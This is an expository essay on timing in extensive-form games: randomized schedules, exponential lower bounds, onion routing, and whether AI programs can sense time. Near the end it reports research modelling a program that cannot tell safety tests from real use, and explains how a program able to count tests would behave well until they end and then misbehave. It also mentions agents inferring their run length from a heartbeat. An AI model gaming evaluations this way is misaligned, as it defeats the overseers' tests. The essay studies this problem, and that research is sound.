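Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and consider a player who moves only once and has a strategy that uses his clock. Jakobsen and colleagues bound how much the clock can help him by replacing it with a fake one. They choose one point in his information set. When he reaches the set, he ignores the real time, draws a random time from the distribution for the chosen point, and does what his strategy prescribes for that time. Wherever he is in the set, the fake time has nearly the same distribution as the real one, so using it lowers his expected payoff by at most ε. He could also use the fake clock in the original game, where he has no real one, so having the real clock raises his expected payoff by at most ε.

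Jakobsen and colleagues replace the player's clock at one move after another. Each replacement adds a loss of at most ε, so the total loss is at most *m*ε if he moves up to *m* times. They conclude that every Nash equilibrium of the original game remains an approximate equilibrium, since a player who had nothing to gain by switching strategies can now gain at most *m*ε.

They also describe a guessing game in which a lone player gains nearly that much. In each of *m* rounds, chance picks one of *k* numbers, and the player either tries to guess it or passes. A guess ends the game, and he gets 1 if it is right. After a pass he learns the number and goes on to the next round, but in the last round he has to guess. Without a clock he wins with probability 1/*k*, whatever he does.

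Now let each question come on schedule with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise let it come late by as many units as the number chance has picked. This is an ε-timing. The player can pass until a question comes late and then read the answer off the delay, which wins with probability

1 − (1 − ε)ᵐ + (1 − ε)ᵐ/*k*.

With ten rounds, a hundred numbers and ε = 0.01, this is about 0.105. Without a clock he could get 0.01, so he has gained about 0.095, slightly less than *m*ε = 0.1.

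The general bound for several moves is not quite right, though, because a player can use the clock at one move to make the timing of the next more informative. Suppose chance picks a secret number from 1 to 100. The player first opens one of a hundred numbered doors, which doesn't affect his payoff, and then receives 1 if he guesses the number correctly. The organiser asks him to choose a door at a random time *t* from 1 to 100 and normally asks for the guess one unit later. If he has opened door *t*, however, the organiser delays the second question by as many extra units as the secret number. For any given door, the extra delay occurs with probability 1/100, so this is a 0.01-timing. But the player can look at his watch, open door *t*, and work out the number from the delay, so he wins every time. He gains 0.99, although *m*ε is only 0.02.

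A weaker version of the result still holds. A player in a finite game has only finitely many possible sequences of actions, and for each one the clock has little influence when ε is small. In any one game, the gain therefore shrinks in proportion to ε, but the constant of proportionality depends on how many choices the player has as well as on how often he moves.

The argument also works only if the other players ignore their clocks, as they do in an equilibrium of the original game. Jakobsen and colleagues state their theorem without this restriction, but players can use the random start time as a shared random number. Suppose one player names heads or tails, and an hour later another player tries to match the choice without having heard it. If the first player names heads at even hours and tails at odd ones, the second can match every time by looking at a watch. The players learn nothing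 about the tree from the times in this case, but they can use them to coordinate. So a timed game can have new equilibria as well as approximate versions of the old ones.

Cooperation may not survive among players who act on very small gains. In the two-player version of Nishihara's dilemma, suppose the organiser draws the first hour at random from 1 to 100. If both players always cooperate until they see a defection, a player with a watch does best by defecting at hour 101, when he must be second. He gets there once in 200 games and gains 1 when he does, an average gain of 0.005 per game. Cooperation is therefore very nearly an equilibrium, but if players take even that gain, it unravels from the last hour backwards.

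### Schedules with growing gaps

A random start is not enough to hide the order of play if players move more than once. Suppose three moves come at times *i*, *i* + 1 and *i* + 2, and a player who makes two of them is not supposed to know which two. If he sees that his moves are two units apart, he knows he made the first and the last.

Jakobsen solves this by making the gap random too. The organiser draws a whole number *K* and leaves 2ᴷ units between successive moves. A player who makes two successive moves sees a gap of 2ᴷ, and a player who makes the first and the last sees 2ᴷ⁺¹. The player learns only the exponent, which is either *K* or *K* + 1, so the exponent has the role that the starting hour had in the coin game. To limit the leak to ε, the organiser needs about 1/ε possible exponents, so the longest gaps are exponential in 1/ε. The starting time also has to come from a range at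 least as wide as these gaps, or the clock readings would reveal information about the order of play.

For longer games, Jakobsen builds each schedule from the previous one. Suppose we have random times *X*₁ < *X*₂ < … < *X*ₙ that hide which one a player has missed. For a game with one more move, we use these times as exponents. The first move comes at a random time from a very wide range, and the gap after the *i*th move is a random number between 1 and roughly 2 to the power *X*ᵢ.

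A player who misses a move in the middle sees the gaps on either side of it as one long gap. The later gap usually comes from a far wider range, so adding the earlier one hardly changes its distribution. For example, adding a random number from 1 to 1,000 to a random number from 1 to 1,000,000 changes the distribution by only about 0.0005 in total variation distance. The player therefore sees almost what he would see if we had deleted the earlier gap from the list. He learns at most what he would learn from the old schedule with one time missing, and the old schedule hid which time that was. If he misses the first move, the wide range of starting times hides the missing gap in the same way.

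Each extra move turns the old times into exponents, so a schedule for *n* moves takes a time given by a tower of *n* − 2 twos with *c*/ε at the top, where *c* is a constant. This is 2^(*c*/ε) for three moves and 2^(2^(*c*/ε)) for four.

To time a whole game, Jakobsen and colleagues put the root at time 0 and give all points at the same depth the same scheduled time. A player who has reached his *j*th move has seen *j* of the scheduled times, and any *j* of them look almost the same as any other *j*. So he learns almost nothing from the times except how many moves he has made, which a player with perfect recall knows anyway.

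This last step works only if the player has made the same number of earlier moves at every point of the information set. Jakobsen and colleagues state the theorem for "all games", but it doesn't cover the absent-minded driver. He has seen one time at the first intersection and two at the second, so he can tell them apart by counting, and the total variation distance is 1 whatever schedule the organiser uses. Example 6 fails for the same reason, because the red door can be the player's first or second. Examples 2 and 3 meet the condition despite their imperfect recall. In his own paper, Jakobsen describes the method for games with perfect recall, but also writes that the result applies to any extensive-form game.

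### Why so much time is necessary

Jakobsen's paper takes its title from a gambling game that isolates the difficulty. A dealer sticks a different whole number on the forehead of each of *n* gamblers, who can see every number but their own. Each gambler names two ranks, such as second smallest and fifth smallest. He wins a dollar from the dealer if his number has the first rank and loses a dollar if it has the second.

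A gambler has to work out which number is missing from the list he sees, just as a player who has made all the moves but one could try to work out which he missed. With *n* gamblers and numbers up to *N*, the least the dealer can expect to lose to a gambler is about 1 divided by the result of taking the logarithm of *N* *n* − 2 times, up to a factor that depends only on *n*. With four gamblers, taking the base-2 logarithm twice gives 4.3 for numbers up to a million and 5.3 for numbers up to a trillion, so the larger numbers hardly help the dealer.

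A player's clues about the order of play depend on how many of the move times he sees. If he sees one of two times, its size is a clue, because later moves have higher times. If he sees two of three, the gap between them is a clue. If he sees three of four, the ratio of the two gaps is a clue, even when the schedule hides how long each gap is. Every further move adds another comparison that the organiser has to disguise.

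A game with three players shows how gaps force exponential times. Chance assigns the players the numbers 1, 2 and 3 at random without telling them who has which. Each player then moves twice, in the order 2, 3, 3, 1, 1, 2, and nobody is meant to learn their own number. The players can guess their numbers for money, as long as the guesses don't affect later play.

Let *A*, *B* and *C* be the gaps between the two moves of the players with numbers 2, 3 and 1. Both of the other gaps fit inside *A* without overlapping, so *A* is greater than *B* + *C*. Since the average of *B* and *C* is at least √(*BC*), taking base-2 logarithms gives

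log *A* ≥ 1 + ½(log *B* + log *C*).

On average, then, log *A* must exceed log *B* or log *C* by at least 1. As in the coin game, a difference of 1 in the averages forces a distance of at least 1/*L*, where *L* is the largest value the logarithms take. So *L* is at least 1/ε, and the longest gap is at least 2 to the power 1/ε. Jakobsen and colleagues prove that letting the times depend on who has which number doesn't help the organiser.

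With one second between moves and ε = 0.01, the game must sometimes last at least 2¹⁰⁰ seconds, which is about three trillion times the age of the universe. If the organiser has only a day, ε can't be lower than about 0.061, and with a year, it can't be lower than about 0.040. Jakobsen and colleagues give a bound of 2 to the power 1/(2ε), because their version lets moves come slightly out of place, but for ε = 0.01 that is still about 36 million years.

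The organiser also cannot confine the long games to rare draws. If games longer than some limit had a total probability of at most 1%, the organiser could rule them out, and ε would rise from 0.01 to at most about 0.0202. The bound for that ε is roughly 25 million years, so more than 1% of games must exceed any shorter limit.

Jakobsen and colleagues prove that the time needed can be much longer. For each whole number *r*, there is a game with 16*r* + 3 players, each moving at most 3*r* times, that needs a time of at least a tower of *r* twos with 1/ε on top, once ε is small enough. For *r* = 1, the game has 19 players and needs a time of at least 2^(1/ε). For *r* = 2, it has 35 players and needs at least 2^(2^(1/ε)).

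Their proof adds players whose moves force the gaps in the schedule to either grow or shrink very fast. If the gaps grow, the other players can take the logarithm of the time since their first move. These logarithms are a timing of a smaller game, which by the previous step needs a tower of *r* − 1 twos, so the original times need a tower of *r* twos. If the gaps shrink, the same argument works backwards from the last move.

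The thresholds for "small enough" in this proof are below 0.01. For *r* = 2, every ε it covers therefore requires a time greater than 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰, which has about 4 × 10²⁹ digits. The unit of time hardly matters. Even in Planck times, the smallest natural unit in physics at about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, the age of the universe has only 61 digits. Jakobsen notes that a schedule of just four moves with ε = 1/200 already requires numbers much larger than that age, and his lower bound has more than 220 digits.

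### Games that need little time

Jakobsen and colleagues ask whether any natural families of games need only a reasonable amount of time. Games with an exact timing don't need random delays. They include poker and every game that Kovařík and colleagues derive from a step-by-step environment.

Games in which each player moves only once form another such family. No player sees a gap between two of their own moves, so a random start is enough however many players there are. Suppose the moves come one unit apart, starting at a random time from 1 to *S*. The distributions of the times of two moves *d* places apart then differ by a distance of *d*/*S*. If a path has at most *n* moves, the organiser can keep this distance to at most ε by choosing *S* = (*n* − 1)/ε. For fifty people who each decide once, a minute apart, ε = 0.01 requires 4,900 possible starting minutes, or about three and a half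 days.

This covers Nishihara's dilemma for any number of players, as well as Gallice and Monzón's donors. The economic models that Jakobsen and colleagues' strict position would exclude are therefore among the easiest to approximate, though only for players who will overlook a very small gain. The games that produce the towers are much less natural. Their players have no choices that matter, and chance shuffles all of them among roles whose order of moves was chosen to make the proof work.

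### Messages that leak through their timing

Designers of communication protocols face the organiser's problem when participants should not learn their place in a sequence. *Timeability in Extensive-Form Games* (Jakobsen, Sørensen and Conitzer, 2016) reports that timeability has implications for onion routing, where a message passes through several relays, and each removes one layer of encryption and learns only where to send the message next.

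Suppose a message passes through three relays and the reply comes back the same way. Even if a relay can't read the messages, it can measure how long the reply takes, and the wait is longest for the relay nearest the sender. If each step takes one unit and the destination waits *u* units before replying, the three relays measure waits of *u* + 6, *u* + 4 and *u* + 2. The destination can hide the difference by drawing *u* at random from 1 to 400, which reduces the distance between the distributions of the nearest and farthest relays' waits to 0.01. At a tenth of a second per step, this delays the reply by up to 40 seconds.

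That is slow for browsing the web but takes far fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ steps, because each relay's wait directly contains only one other relay's wait, which in turn contains a smaller one. The waiting time grows exponentially when one participant's wait must contain two others' waits in sequence, as in the game with the order 2, 3, 3, 1, 1, 2. A designer who must hide roles like the ones in that game can't rely on delays alone.

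Protocols, however, can use extra traffic as well as delays. *SoK on Performance Bounds in Anonymous Communication* (2020) describes a "trilemma" in which a system can have only two of three things: short delays, little extra traffic and strong anonymity. *Techreport* (2026), a study of how to hide the network locations of computers that help run the cryptocurrency system Ethereum, credits the result to Das and colleagues. A designer who needs strong anonymity without long delays can therefore send every participant a message at every step, with most of the messages being dummies that look like the real ones. The organiser of a game can't add dummy messages without asking for moves that the tree doesn't contain.

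## Playing the excluded games by changing the agents

Random delays change a game's timetable but keep the same players. An organiser could instead keep the game tree and use different players. Some games are unplayable because people can't forget on cue, and others because people can check the time, but some agents differ from people in these respects.

### One player made of several people

One candidate is Isbell's organisation of agents with shared interests. As Piccione and Rubinstein describe it, each agent gets instructions in advance, and together these make up the organisation's strategy. The organisation can "forget" without any agent losing a memory, either because the agents can't talk to one another or because the instructions have to be so simple that agents in different situations get the same ones.

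Two people can play Example 2 in this way. Ann sees what chance picked and either stops or goes on. If she goes on, Bob chooses between L and R without seeing anything, and they share the payoff. Both can wear watches, because the organiser can always ask Bob at the same hour.

The absent-minded driver's game needs a more careful setup. Suppose two drivers sit in separate offices and steer the car remotely, one at each intersection. A coin toss decides who gets the first intersection, and the other driver gets a call only if the car continues. Neither knows which intersection is on his screen. Both follow the same card, which has the instruction to continue with probability *p*. Their expected payoff is 4*p* − 3*p*², so the best value of *p* is 2/3, the same as in the plan made in the bar.

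To reproduce the absent-minded driver's information set, the organisation has to require the two drivers' cards to be identical. If the cards could differ, then even drivers in separate offices could agree beforehand that one would always exit and the other always continue. They would then average 2, as Gilboa's two agents can.

Splitting the driver into two remote drivers makes it possible to hide the order from them even if they have watches. A single driver could count the clock times he had seen, but each remote driver sees only one, so a random start time hides the order from them as well as it does in the coin-and-guess game.

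Whoever writes the card faces the same decision problem as the single driver planning in the bar, but a driver at an intersection faces a different one. With the best card, each driver gets a call with probability ½ + ½ × 2/3 = 5/6, so a call gives him new information. Bayes' rule then gives a probability of ½ ÷ 5/6 = 3/5 that he is at the first intersection. The single driver's consistent belief was also 3/5, but halfers could object that he had known all along that he would reach an intersection. A remote driver also can't decide for his colleague, so premise 4 is false and he has no reason to depart from the card. The team can therefore play the tree, but it avoids the paradox by removing the features that people disagreed about.

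Piccione and Rubinstein mention another agent who could play the driver's part without forgetting anything. He has a perfect mental picture of every intersection but can't infer from the pictures that he is now at the seventeenth. This limitation is more plausible with seventeen intersections than with two.

### Wiping a memory between rounds

Luck can hide a difference in skill between two poker programs. Jakobsen and colleagues describe a way to reduce the effect of luck. The programs play a series of hands, the organisers wipe both programs' memories, and the programs play the same hands again with their roles reversed, so each program gets the good cards once. Without the wipe, a program would have its opponent's cards in memory during the second round, because it held them in the first.

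Human players can't do this, so matches between people and programs have generally used two people in separate rooms, each playing against their own copy of the program. Both rooms get the same hands, but with the human and program roles swapped. The two people are a team in Isbell's sense, standing in for one person who could forget.

A clock does no harm in the poker match, since knowing that this is the second round doesn't reveal anybody's cards. But someone who wiped his memory to play the absent-minded driver would also have to hide the clock, because the time could tell him which intersection he had reached.

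### Clocks that an organiser can bend

Games like the coin-and-guess game require players who can't tell what time it is, though nobody has to forget anything. Jakobsen and colleagues ask how inaccurate the players' sense of time would have to be. They let the organiser choose when each move happens and, within limits, what time the player perceives. If *t* is the true wait between two of a player's moves, the perceived wait must lie between *l*(*t*) and *u*(*t*), where *l*(*t*) ≤ *t* ≤ *u*(*t*).

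These limits apply only to waits between a player's own moves, so the model also covers players who don't know when the game began. If each player moves only once, not knowing this is enough to make the game playable. In the coin-and-guess game, each player could have an accurate stopwatch that starts when the question arrives, so it reads zero whether the player is first or second. If the players have no other source of information about the time, they can play the game exactly as drawn. The same is true of Nishihara's dilemma.

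If players move more than once, their clocks have to be wrong as well. Suppose the organiser can make a clock run fast or slow by a factor of at most *c*. For any particular game with perfect recall, a large enough *c* is sufficient. For example, suppose three players move in the order 2, 3, 3, 1, 1, 2, with moves a minute apart. Player 2 waits five minutes between turns and the others wait one. With *c* = √5, the organiser can make all of these waits feel like about 2.24 minutes. The game then takes a few minutes, whereas with accurate clocks it could take longer than the age of the universe.

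But no single *c* works for every game. For any whole numbers *c* and *r*, Jakobsen and colleagues describe a game with 16(2*c*⁴ + *r*) + 11 players that still takes at least a tower of *r* twos with 1/ε on top, once ε is small enough. With *r* = 1, the game has 539 players if clocks can be wrong by a factor of 2, and 320,027 if they can be wrong by a factor of 10. The proof works like the one for perfect clocks, except that the gaps in the schedule must differ by more than the clocks' possible error, so that the players can still put them in the right order.

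The result changes completely if the possible distortion grows without limit, so that the ratio of *u*(*t*) to *l*(*t*) can be as large as we like for long enough waits. Every game with perfect recall then has an exact timing. Let *M* be the largest number of points on any path through the tree. The organiser leaves the same gap *t*₀ between each point and the next, and makes it long enough that

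*M* × *l*(*Mt*₀) ≤ *u*(*t*₀).

Such a gap exists because the organiser can stretch or shrink some long wait by a factor of at least *M*². The organiser adjusts the clocks so that every player perceives their first move at time *d* = *l*(*Mt*₀), their second at 2*d*, and so on. Each player therefore perceives equal intervals between their own moves, however many moves others make in between.

The limits allow this. The true wait between two of a player's moves is between *t*₀ and *Mt*₀, so the shortest wait the player could perceive is at most *l*(*Mt*₀) = *d*, and the longest is at least *u*(*t*₀) ≥ *Md*. The construction only needs perceived waits of *d*, 2*d* and so on, up to at most *Md*, which all fall within this range.

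For example, suppose a clock can show as little as the square root of the true number of minutes. In the three-player game, the organiser can set the true waits to 5 and 25 minutes. Since √25 = 5, every player can perceive a wait of five minutes.

With these clocks, a player can learn from the time only how many moves they have made, which a player with perfect recall already knows. The absent-minded driver is again an exception, although Jakobsen and colleagues state the theorem for every game. Distorting his clock doesn't help unless he also loses count of his moves.

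Relativity offers a way to do this with accurate clocks, at least in theory. In the twin paradox, a traveller who makes a round trip at close to the speed of light ages less than a twin who stays at home. Jakobsen and colleagues remark that an organiser could use this to time games that otherwise can't be timed exactly, provided the players can't feel acceleration. In the coin-and-guess game, the player who goes first could wait at home for an hour, while the other travels at 87% of the speed of light and returns when two hours have passed at home. Each player's watch would show one hour when their question came. Jakobsen and colleagues leave open whether anything similar would work on players with perfect accelerometers.

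The obstruction therefore affects agents with a usable sense of time, and even a rough sense can be enough for it to apply. An agent with perfect recall and no sense of time doesn't need bent clocks. It can play any game with perfect recall, including the coin-and-guess game, with one move a minute in the order of the tree.

### Programs that forget to order

Forgetting is much easier to arrange for software than for people. In *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer (2019) writes that making human players forget specific information is generally impossible or morally wrong. The designer of an AI system can choose almost any arrangement, from a system that forgets everything immediately to one that shares all its data about all its users.

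Conitzer suggests that we may think of a program as two agents if its memory is wiped when it starts work for a new user. On this view, an absent-minded program is hard to distinguish from a team with identical cards. The distinction matters little to the designer, who is in the same position as the driver in the bar. Conitzer thinks designers have a strong power to commit their programs to a policy, and might as well use it whichever decision theory is right.

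Conitzer also turns the Sleeping Beauty problem into an engineering question. A car's software takes over only in certain dangerous situations and keeps no record of them. Half the cars have careful drivers, who get into one such situation, and half have careless drivers, who get into two. The question is how likely the driver is to be careful when the software takes over. On average, one takeover in three involves a careful driver, which is the thirder's answer. If the software could read the car's mileage, it might estimate this more accurately, because a car's second dangerous situation happens at a higher mileage than its first.

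Tewolde and colleagues use absentmindedness to model safety tests. A developer tests a program in simulation and releases it only if it behaves well. The program can't tell a test from real use, and it forgets each test. In one of their examples, the program gets a payoff of 10 for misbehaving in real use, 1 for behaving well there, and 0 for misbehaving in a test.

Suppose the developer always runs exactly one test. If the program behaves well with probability *g* each time, it expects

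*g*(10 − 9*g*).

This is the driver's problem with 10 in place of 4. Failing the test is the first exit, misbehaving after release is the second, and behaving well throughout leads to the motel. The program does best by behaving well with probability 5/9. With *n* tests, a program that behaves well with probability *g* each time has an expected payoff of *g*ⁿ(10 − 9*g*). The best *g* is 10*n* ÷ [9(*n* + 1)], or 1 if that is larger than 1, which is about 74% with two tests and 100% with nine or more. So repeated tests can make a program behave well, as well as catch it misbehaving, but only if it can't count them. A program that knew when the nine tests were over would behave well until then and misbehave afterwards, for a payoff of 10 instead of 1. Tewolde and colleagues cite the real case of Volkswagen diesel cars, whose software detected when their emissions were being measured.

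A counter can also let a program recover private data it was meant to forget. Tewolde and colleagues describe a program that searches for suitable candidates, such as blood donors. It remembers the suitable people it has picked but must forget picking the unsuitable ones. They compare this to playing Battleship and forgetting every miss. If such a program went through the candidates in a fixed order and knew how many picks it had made, it could work out whom it had rejected.

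In games with several players, the others also need to believe that a program has forgotten. Berker and colleagues' investment bot, for example, attracts a customer only if she trusts that it can't remember whether her free trial is over. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, study players who can take a pill that makes them forget chosen information, while everyone else sees them take it. A buyer that is a program could use the equivalent of this pill to inspect an invention and then forget it if the two sides don't agree on a price. Otherwise, the seller would have to give the idea away to show that it was worth buying.

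Schlegel and Sun propose to enforce the forgetting with secure hardware, which runs a program in isolation from the rest of the computer and lets outsiders verify which program is running. They acknowledge that the guarantee isn't perfect. Researchers have attacked such hardware by measuring how long it takes to fetch data, so it too can leak information.

### Whether programs can tell the time

The evidence on programs' sense of time comes mostly from large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots. These models have no internal clock. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) point out that a model does no computing while it waits for a message, so it can't tell how long it has been idle. But the length of a text gives it a clue about how long the text took to write. Wang and colleagues showed six models pairs of answers and told them that the same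 model had written both at a constant speed. The models' accuracy in picking the answer that took longer to write ranged from 67% to 92%.

Models have done worse at estimating how long their own answers took. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, found that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, estimated 42 seconds for answers that had taken 8. For multi-step tasks that had taken ten minutes, it estimated 30 seconds.

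Newer models do much better if they can read a record of their work. For *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three models how long they had spent on tasks they had just finished. With the record, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was typically wrong by a factor of 1.07. When the researchers removed timestamps, other explicit time cues and the model's hidden reasoning, its typical error rose to a factor of 5.4. Without these cues, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were wrong by a factor of about 2.6. Much of this error came from short quiz questions. On the other tasks, the three models were typically wrong by a factor of 1.4 to 2.

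These models could therefore still estimate time without timestamps, though poorly, since a list of completed steps is a rough clock. The theorems about bent clocks don't apply directly, because the models' timing errors are averages rather than limits, and no organiser chose them.

A program that can use an ordinary clock may keep time well. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked the models to work for a set period. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, compared with 39% for Sol and 4% for Fable 5.1.

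A program that has a clock may still use it badly. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026), users returned to a conversation weeks after the date of an appointment. The models tested reliably checked the date, and even noted in their reasoning that the appointment had passed, but many still told the user to prepare for it. An organiser couldn't rely on this mistake, because it disappeared when the researchers told the models outright that the date had passed, and because an exact timing has to work even against players who use everything they know.

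It would be safer to control everything the program reads. In a game with perfect recall, the organiser can run the program only when its turn comes and give it only a list of its own information sets and actions so far. By the definition of perfect recall, this list is the same at every point of an information set. The program therefore receives the same input at each point and chooses each action with the same probability, so it can play the game exactly as drawn. It can also play the absent-minded driver's game exactly as drawn if the organiser restarts it at each intersection with the same message and a new random draw.

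This works only if the program gets no other clue about the time or the number of moves, so the organiser would have to leave the date out of its instructions and give it no access to a clock, logs or outside signals. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite an investigation of agents that used an external "heartbeat" to work out when their runs would end. The agents are believed to come from OpenAI's internal runs.
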